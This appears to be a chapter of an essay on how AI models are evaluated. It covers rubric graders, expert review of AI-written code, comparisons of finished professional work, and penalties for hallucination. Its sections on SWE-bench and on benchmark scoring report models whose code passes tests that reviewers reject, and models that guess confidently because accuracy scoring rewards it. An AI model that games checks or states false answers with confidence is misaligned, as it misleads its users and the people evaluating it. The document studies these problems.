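GPT-4 is out of date, and more recent evidence suggests that a grader doesn't have to be a leading model if its instructions are good enough. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two mid-priced models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then graded all the answers three times.

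Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the graders for 0.2%. Putting more effort into writing answers raised one model's average from 79% to 93% of full marks, but putting more effort into grading changed the marks by less than one percentage point. Two leading models gave almost the same marks as the cheaper ones. The graders gave an empty answer sheet zero every time, and they gave the official answers 99% on average, so they weren't just agreeing on arbitrary marks.

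Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and measured the share of the variation in scores that came from real differences between answers rather than from the graders. This share was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without the detailed criteria but with the official answer, where there was one. When Lin removed the official answer too, the share fell to 0.628 and the graders marked more generously. They still separated good answers from bad on questions they could work out for themselves, but did much worse on those where they needed the official answer.

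This supports model grading for the many questions that have a known answer people can express in different ways. It is weaker support for grading judgment, because the graders relied mostly on the official answer. The exam boards publish no official answers for essays, and the six sets of essays scored within four percentage points of each other whatever guidance the graders had. Either the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart, and Lin had no human markers to settle which.

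### Grading moral reasoning

*MoReBench* is a more direct test of the method on judgment tasks. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, with 23,018 criteria in total. In one, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to press on for medical data that the team can't collect again this season, even though its most reliable climber is showing early signs of altitude sickness. In others, the model has to act on its own, for example as an AI chess tutor whose students have stopped thinking for themselves.

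Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates, wrote and reviewed the benchmark's criteria. For each dilemma, one of them wrote at least 20 criteria. Each criterion had to cover a single point that most good answers would include, whichever option they recommended. The experts gave each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important) and put it in one of five groups: identifying what matters, reasoning clearly, weighing considerations logically, giving helpful guidance and avoiding harmful advice. A second expert then reviewed the list, with instructions to remove criteria that assumed moral claims many philosophers reject.

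To choose a grader, the researchers had two experts mark three models' answers to 100 dilemmas, criterion by criterion. They picked one expert's marks at random as the standard and compared the resulting 7,176 verdicts with those of candidate graders. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. The F1 score for "met" combines precision (how many of the grader's "met" verdicts the expert shares) with recall (how many of the expert's "met" verdicts the grader finds). Macro-F1 penalizes a grader that gives the same verdict every time. If 80% of criteria are met, a grader that always answers "met" is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 44%.

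The researchers calculated macro-F1 separately for each of the three models' answers and for the two kinds of dilemma, then compared graders by their lowest result. GPT-5 came first with 77.46% but cost $156. They chose GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, because it reached 76.29% for $1.91. The second human expert scored 72.87% on the same measure, so GPT-oss-120b matched the chosen expert slightly better than another expert did. Neither figure measures how often the verdicts were correct.

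They also checked whether the criteria favoured one side. Experts wrote strong arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. One set averaged 53% and the other 55%, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is good evidence that the rubrics do not simply reward a preferred conclusion, whereas a stored answer would have. The scores also separated poor arguments from good ones, but they separated medium quality from high less reliably.

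The working that 14 models wrote before their final answers satisfied, on average, 81.1% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those on weighing considerations logically. In its working on the chess case, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro never inferred that students who rely on the tutor may play worse in tournaments. Scores on mathematics, coding and general reasoning tests did not predict scores on the dilemmas. In *MoReBench*, a summary of the work for the data company Scale AI, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) conclude that models have learned to avoid harm without learning to reason well about moral conflicts.

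The results don't fully support that conclusion. A model can satisfy a negative criterion by saying nothing, and both criteria on harm in the expedition rubric are negative. The visible working is also incomplete, because some companies publish only a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1% on its working and 74.3% on its final answers. When all the models were graded on their final answers instead of their working, the score for logic rose to 64.9%, and the gap between harm and logic shrank from 33 points to 20. With only 14 models, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.53 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so a moderate link with mathematics or coding could have gone unnoticed.

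The experts' scores are a further reason for caution. Their best arguments scored 53% to 55%, while the models' final answers to the larger set of public dilemmas averaged 72.3%. This gap is weak evidence that the models reason better than philosophers, because the models' answers were considerably longer, and a longer answer has more chances to mention what the rubric lists. The benchmark therefore includes a second score, which multiplies the first by 1,000 and divides it by the average length in characters. This reverses some rankings. On visible working, GPT-5 beats Claude Opus 4.1 by 61.3 to 50.9 on the first score but loses by 15.7 to 40.0 on the second. The correction is severe, since a perfect answer of 4,000 characters would score 25, while a 1,000-character answer with a first score of only 50 would score 50.

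### What the rubric's authors decide

A rubric turns one large judgment into many small ones. Two philosophers might disagree about how good an answer's moral reasoning is but quickly agree on whether it mentions the danger to the rest of the team. Small questions suit a cheap grader, and the results show a developer what an answer lacked. According to *PaperBench*, rubrics can be less finely divided when graders are more reliable, so some of the work of dividing them may disappear as models improve.

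Someone still has to choose the criteria and their weights, and if they choose badly, the total can be absurd even when the grader judges every criterion correctly. In the expedition rubric, an answer earns three points for noting that Maya, Alex's friend, seems to want to continue, the same as for reaching a clear conclusion. It loses three for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with Maya. The weights, ignoring their signs, add up to 51, so an answer that recommended abandoning a sick climber but did everything else right would score 48 out of 51, or 94%.

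The wording of criteria matters as much as their weight. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined the 11,450 criteria in the public half of *MoReBench*. They had GPT-5.4 look for criteria that broke the benchmark's own rule that each one be general enough to apply to most good answers. It flagged and rewrote 44% of the criteria, and a second model reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3% for the same answers.

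Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that the original results underrated the models. They may be right, but broader criteria are easier to meet, so some rise was likely in any case. The new version also barely distinguishes between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores 89.0%, and GPT-5.4 scores 89.9%. We can't tell from a grader's verdicts on the criteria whether the original ones were too narrow or usefully demanding, because that depends on what counts as good moral reasoning.

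Using the same general rubric for every question would require fewer decisions, but it can make grading less accurate. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that, on a set of health questions, several graders were better at picking the good answer with criteria written for each question than with general criteria or none. Experts find question-specific criteria tedious to write, and the work grows with every question added.

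Models could also write the rubrics. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, the models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' rubrics and included many points the experts had left out. Overlap with experts' rubrics may not be enough, however. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tested rubrics for health questions written by a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. They overlapped moderately with the experts' rubrics, and scores from the two were correlated. But when the researchers revised answers to satisfy the model's criteria, the answers' scores on the experts' criteria did not improve.

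## The case for review by experts

Suppose the woman adds that her father has lately become confused in the evenings. A geriatrician would want the chatbot's reply to address this, because older people who are already confused are more likely to become delirious after an operation, and some never fully recover. A rubric for questions about surgery may have no criterion for mentioning this risk.

A rubric's author can add a criterion only for a problem they have thought of. Experts reading an answer can recognise a fault they didn't foresee. Much of what they know has never been listed, and many of them would struggle to list it. They can also give reasons for a verdict, so a colleague can dispute it and a developer can fix whatever caused it. People who favour expert review therefore see a stored answer or a rubric as a record of what some expert thought of earlier. If it conflicts with the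 opinion of a competent expert who has read the model's answer, they trust the expert.

Software is a good place to test this view because the same code often gets both an automatic test and a review by an experienced programmer.

### Code that passes its tests

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automated and expert verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI had abandoned a month earlier. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which are three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025).

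The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted the change or asked for revisions and gave a reason. METR counted any change that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. To check this rule, it showed the maintainers 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one task. OpenAI's audit found many more unfair tests, but it concentrated on tasks that a model kept failing.

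The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and that the projects had already accepted in real life. This time they accepted only 68%. A rejection is therefore not proof that the code is bad, and METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted rate = model's acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human change passed the tests.

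On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points above the rate at which maintainers accepted their work. The adjustment, which divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, narrowed the gap to 24.2 points. Together, these figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

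The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR also tried a softer standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met roughly that standard, but the models' scores under it were still only about half their test scores.

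The mildest reason for rejection was poor quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other changes fixed the problem but broke something else, and some did not fix the problem at all, even though they had passed the tests. The reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes only a little more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its rejections were now only for poor quality. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks (61 and 63), but the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse.

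METR also converted the results into a time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks.

METR cautions that its study does not show the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. The apparent widening of the gap, by almost 10 points a year, largely disappears when only the best models of their time are compared. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

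METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, was a smaller, earlier study of 18 tasks from two other projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair each one, compared with an average of 1.3 hours to write the original changes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. In the later study, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which makes the gap that study found more striking.

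Expert standards can be written down, however. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Cognition for which more than 20 maintainers turned their own standards into tests and rubrics. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. One task asks for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, but if someone later redirects the warnings, only the first line will move. An experienced programmer would object to this, and the rubric now catches it without a programmer having to review the change.

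In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. By October the best score on a revised version was 54.6%, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. The revision also changed the rules, for example by giving zero to models that looked up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but models are evidently getting better at the things METR's maintainers complained about. Writing down the standards took the maintainers more than 40 hours per task, or over 6,000 hours for the full set of 150. They spent part of that time writing deliberately bad solutions to see whether the rubric would catch them.

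### Work that is cheap to check

If models do best on the parts of a job that a program can test, benchmarks made of those parts will overstate how well models do the whole job. A relevant study is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and ran its own evaluations.

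METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents completed some projects that would take human experts days or weeks. These were projects where progress was easy to verify, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code run faster. The agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent's moves. The evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. Outsiders can't check all of it, because the companies could withhold non-public information. Models have also improved a great deal since March, so the gap between the two kinds of task may now be smaller.

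A later analysis of METR's benchmark tasks found little support for the idea that tasks are easier for models because they are easy to check. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent could easily measure its own progress and whether the task needed new ideas. The analysis compared these ratings with how much better or worse four models had done than the task's length would predict. The relationships were weak, and for one of the three properties that had seemed most promising, the relationship was the opposite of the one expected.

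The analyst still believes that models are much stronger on some kinds of task than others, and mostly blames the data and method for the result. A program could grade every task in the set, so the analysis could not compare these tasks with work that only an expert could assess. The analysis does not refute METR's broad observation, but it makes the simple explanation for it less certain. Familiarity with a task may matter as much, since developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can score.

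### Comparing finished work

Most professional work doesn't come with tests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks that people in 44 occupations supplied from their own jobs, in which they had 14 years of experience on average. The tasks take an expert about seven hours and end in a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering design. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled products made by people and by models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, and the experts ranked its product at least as high as the human one 47.6% of the time.

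The experts also explained their choices, which revealed problems that a win rate alone would not have identified. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and more than half of its PDF files had contained stray black squares. The researchers prompted it to convert its files to images and check them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and the experts preferred its work five percentage points more often.

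It would not have shown how bad the losses were either. When the researchers gave a sample of GPT-5's losing products to further experts, the experts most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that could do real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's product was better than the human's.

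To save time, the researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5. They scored each verdict 1 if it favoured the model, 0 if it favoured the human and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts, *H* and *A*, is 1 − |*H* − *A*|. If an expert prefers the model's work and the grader's verdict is a tie, their agreement is 1 − |1 − 0.5| = 0.5. Average agreement across the products was 65.7% between the grader and the experts, and 70.8% among the experts themselves.

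This is good evidence that the grader is useful, but the gap between it and the experts is relatively larger than it looks, because a grader that declared every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure. The experts scored about 21 points above 50%, and the grader about 16. Agreement was also highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, and it fell as the models improved. The grader did worse on strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it was built from one and favoured work like its own. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because it had no internet access or struggled with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues offer it as a cheaper substitute but still recommend human experts. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found that in medicine, too, how closely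 model graders match experts varies with the task and the criterion.

GDPval leaves out part of what experts do. Its prompts supply the full context, but in many jobs the hard part is working out what needs doing. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to find the missing context. The woman's question about her father resembles the shortened prompts more than the full ones.

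### The same verdict by another route

Even a grader that always agreed with experts might reach its judgments in a different way. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to label 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, whose staff rate sites by a set procedure that covers accuracy, corrections and ownership. The models caught between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They were less accurate on the reliable ones, and two of the models labeled about a third of those unreliable.

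The researchers then withheld the homepages and gave the models only each site's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of the models' apparent assessment of the pages therefore did not depend on the pages' content, probably because the models had learned the sites' reputations in training. Loru and colleagues call this epistemia, an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking.

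The difference matters when a source's reputation no longer matches its quality. If a respected local newspaper changes hands and starts inventing stories, a fact-checker who reads it will notice, but a model that relies on its name may not. Loru and colleagues also found that the models were more likely to call a reliable site unreliable if it leaned to the right. They attribute this to associations in the training data, where extreme language and misinformation often occur together, rather than to any political preference. A model that grades medical advice could similarly reward the cautious phrases that good advice usually contains, whether or not the advice suits the patient.

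This argument has limits. An experienced fact-checker could also rate many well-known sites from the address alone, and the study did not test how well experts would do that, though it did have 50 members of the public assess Italian news sites by the same steps as a model. On the 27 sites that both assessed, the public's labels bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The model identified every unreliable site but misjudged many reliable ones. The evidence about how the models reached their ratings is indirect, since it comes partly from keywords they generated as explanations. All the models tested are also well behind today's best.

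The case for expert review needs only the point that agreement on familiar cases may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Gürdal and Torul (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Silicon Experts*, which compares 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. The models usually leaned the same way as the consensus, but they did systematically worse where the economists were divided, which is where a second opinion would be most valuable. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a much broader claim, that language models complete patterns and do not form beliefs or models of the world. That is hard to reconcile with a model's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, since there was no proof for it to remember.

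Using several models as graders may not help much. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* reports that eight models' ratings of news sources had an average correlation of 0.81 with one another but only 0.59 with those of human experts. If the models share their mistakes, averaging their scores will not remove those mistakes.

### Cost, delay and noise

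Expert review is expensive. In GDPval, an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, worth about $86 at typical wages, and the researchers think this understates the cost of such experienced people. They ran each model three times on 220 tasks and had three experts judge each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At over an hour per comparison, scoring one model takes about a year of full-time work.

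Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what review does to the time that a model saves. Suppose an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *w* the chance that the model's work is good enough, and *H* the time the expert needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes, *R* 109, *w* 0.39 and *H* 404. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model produced its work 90 times faster than the expert, but with review the whole process was only 1.12 times faster. Even if its work were always good enough, the review would limit the gain to a factor of about 3.6.

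In open-source software, a short prompt can produce a proposed change that takes far longer to review. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that the number of changes waiting for review at Apache DataFusion, a data-processing project, rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted 12 in under three hours. Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners and calls the extra burden "reviewability debt", which builds up when code arrives without a rationale, adequate checks or a person who will answer for it. Lamb still supports human review because he sees a lot of AI-written code that is correct but solves the wrong problem.

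Finding independent experts may also get harder. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR had to rethink a study of programmers because more of them were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who signed up. The study was about productivity, but experts could become similarly reluctant to review without AI, and an expert who asks a model what to think of another model's answer is no longer an independent check on it.

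Experts are also inconsistent. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One person did all the reviewing for pytest, so we can't tell whether the project or the reviewer was stricter. Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces this random disagreement, at several times the cost, but doesn't remove preferences the reviewers share. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on the look of its documents and GPT-5 on accuracy. If a profession overvalues good-looking slides, its experts' scores will reflect that.

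Faults can also get past reviewers. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 changes that open-source projects had accepted from AI agents, along with 5,044 human changes to the same projects. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' would. An accepted change wasn't necessarily reviewed carefully, so the missed faults may reflect hurried reviewing more than the limits of expertise.

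Review is harder when the model knows more than the reviewer. When GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the answers in *TheoPhysEval*, the physicists could redo their calculations, and a program could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But if a model recommends against the father's operation for a reason his geriatrician has never considered, neither a calculation nor a proof checker can show which of them is right. The geriatrician can look up the evidence the model cites and ask it to explain its advice, but may still reject good advice because it is unfamiliar, or accept bad advice because the explanation is persuasive.

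## Whether honesty about uncertainty can be scored

If nobody can check a model's reasons for advising against the father's operation, his daughter at least needs to know how far to trust the advice. A good doctor who is unsure will tell her. Language models often write as confidently when they are wrong as when they are right, and benchmark scoring may be part of the cause.

Honesty about uncertainty is easiest to score when the question has a known answer, because an evaluator can then compare the model's confidence with whether its answer was correct.

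### Why guessing pays

Most fixed-answer benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that is wrong. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing a date correctly, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so the model should guess to maximize its expected score.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why models keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

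Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. A pretrained model assigns a probability to any statement, so an evaluator could use it to sort valid statements from false ones by looking at which get a high probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it writes is tied to how badly it would do at this sorting:

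error rate ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *m* is the share of statements the model would sort wrongly in a set that is half valid and half false. *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid and false statements it could make, and *δ* measures how far its probabilities are from the real frequencies. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates, and pretraining tends to make *δ* small, so the error rate depends mainly on *m*. If a stranger's birthday never appears in the training text, no pattern in the text will help the model pick out the right date, so both *m* and the error rate are large.

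The paper also estimates a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. This is because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many never appear. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

This doesn't make hallucination unavoidable. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Developers already train models after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, and could teach them to abstain at that stage. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this, because a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine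 give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model grader and a 10-point scale. Its instructions put an unhelpful answer at 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors at 5 or 6, so a wrong guess can still score higher than abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a striking example. They ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

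| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

Judged only by accuracy, o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy had therefore been lower only because it abstained.

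The example shows that accuracy rewards guessing. It is weaker evidence for the larger claim that developers have trained models to guess for this reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy on this test, so developers don't always follow the incentive.

### Charging for wrong answers

The obvious repair is to take points off for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect to earn

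*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

by answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An evaluator who wants models to answer only when they are more than *t* sure can set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty, which gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. If it is 80% sure, it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3, which the 2026 paper uses.) A threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9, and a threshold of zero has no penalty, as in ordinary marking.

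Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns zero, answering has an expected score of 0.6 for a model that is 60% confident, so abstaining is again the better choice.

Exam boards have penalised wrong answers for decades, including in Indian entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues suggest that evaluators state the penalty in the question, and that they do this in the popular benchmarks instead of building separate ones for hallucination. Without a stated penalty, a model cannot infer how cautious it should be, and the right amount of caution varies. A made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone, whereas a made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm.

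In February 2026 they tested whether penalties would change which techniques a developer adopts. They chose a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. They then scored four leading models of the time with and without this check:

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without and with the check |
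|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 0.14, 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it for all four if they used the penalty. The penalty reversed the decision even when the questions didn't mention it. In that case, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty in the questions mattered more for models without the check, because it led them to abstain more. Grok 4's score without the check, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the penalty was stated.

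Kalai and colleagues also report that, once the rules are stated, the technique helps even when errors carry no penalty. But for that case they used a different technique, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The result shows that answering twice is useful, but not that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

All four models were badly overconfident when the penalty for errors was high. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 and no check, they all scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. A model that makes the same mistake twice will still pass the check.

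A more basic objection is that people don't state penalties when they ask questions. The daughter won't add "a wrong answer loses three points" to her question about surgery. A test with stated penalties measures how well a model follows a given threshold, so we learn less from it about how cautious the model is by default. Kalai and colleagues accept that unstated rules are closer to real use.

### What benchmarks have adopted

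The best-known benchmark to adopt penalties since the 2025 paper is AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, score a model by

100 × (*c* − *i*)/*n*

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of wrong ones and *n* the total number of questions. A wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns, so it pays to answer when the chance of being right is above 50%. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. If the correct figure is 24.8 and a model gives 25, a grader marks the answer as partially correct, and it earns zero, the same as abstaining.

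Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy in the paper, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the index with 4.8, despite an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly, or about 49% of all questions, which puts its index at roughly −10. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation of the index, but it is also a fair description of how those models behaved if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good.

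Models have improved a lot since then. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a best score of 13 at the benchmark's launch. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gains, because when the revised version came out in October 2026, the 86 models tested scored almost the same on its public and private questions.

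Fable 5.2, the leading model, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and abstains on about 9%, so it still gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 9 points, as a 90% threshold requires, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, although the model might abstain more often if it were told about the higher penalty.

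Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The rate is misleading when used alone, because a model can get a low one by abstaining whenever it lacks the answer, however little it knows. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%, but the next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

Some evaluators have extended the idea to longer work. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, a document that meets every rubric criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This rule penalizes invented facts, but does not itself reward a model for pointing out which of its conclusions are doubtful.

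### Scoring a stated probability

Whether a model abstains conveys very little about how sure it is. If it answers only when it is more than 75% sure, it answers at both 76% and 99%. A family considering an operation would rather hear that there is about a one in five chance that the father will never live alone again.

Anyone can state a number, so the score has to reward stating the right one. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so lower is better. When the event's true chance is *q*, the expected penalty is

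*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast. The forecaster controls only (*p* − *q*)², which reaches its minimum of zero when *p* = *q*. If the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Stating 1 gives 0.3² + 0.21 = 0.30, and stating 0.5 gives 0.25.

Squaring the distance between the forecast and the outcome is essential. If the penalty were the distance itself, a forecaster who believed an event had a probability of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1, and so would do best by exaggerating.

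Pretraining itself scores the model's next-word predictions with a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic one. Kalai and colleagues note that this tends to make pretrained models well calibrated, so that about 70% of the things they give a 70% probability are true. They show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and that later training can undo this. A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. It may correctly give each possible birthday a probability of 1/365, but if it then states one date without mentioning the odds, it will almost always be wrong.

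### Forecasts that come true or don't

A forecasting benchmark asks for the probability of events that haven't happened yet, records the answers and waits. Suppose three models forecast whether each of 100 patients will go home within a week of an operation, and 70 of them do:

| Model | Forecasts | Patients who went home | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for all 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.21 |
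| B | 90% for 60 patients, 40% for the other 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | 0.15 |
| C | 99% for the same 60, 10% for the other 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | 0.19 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B is far more useful because it can tell the patients apart, and its better Brier score reflects this. Model C sorts the patients as well as B, but its probabilities are too extreme. It still scores better than A, so a good Brier score doesn't prove that a model's probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. An evaluator who cares about honesty should look at calibration too.

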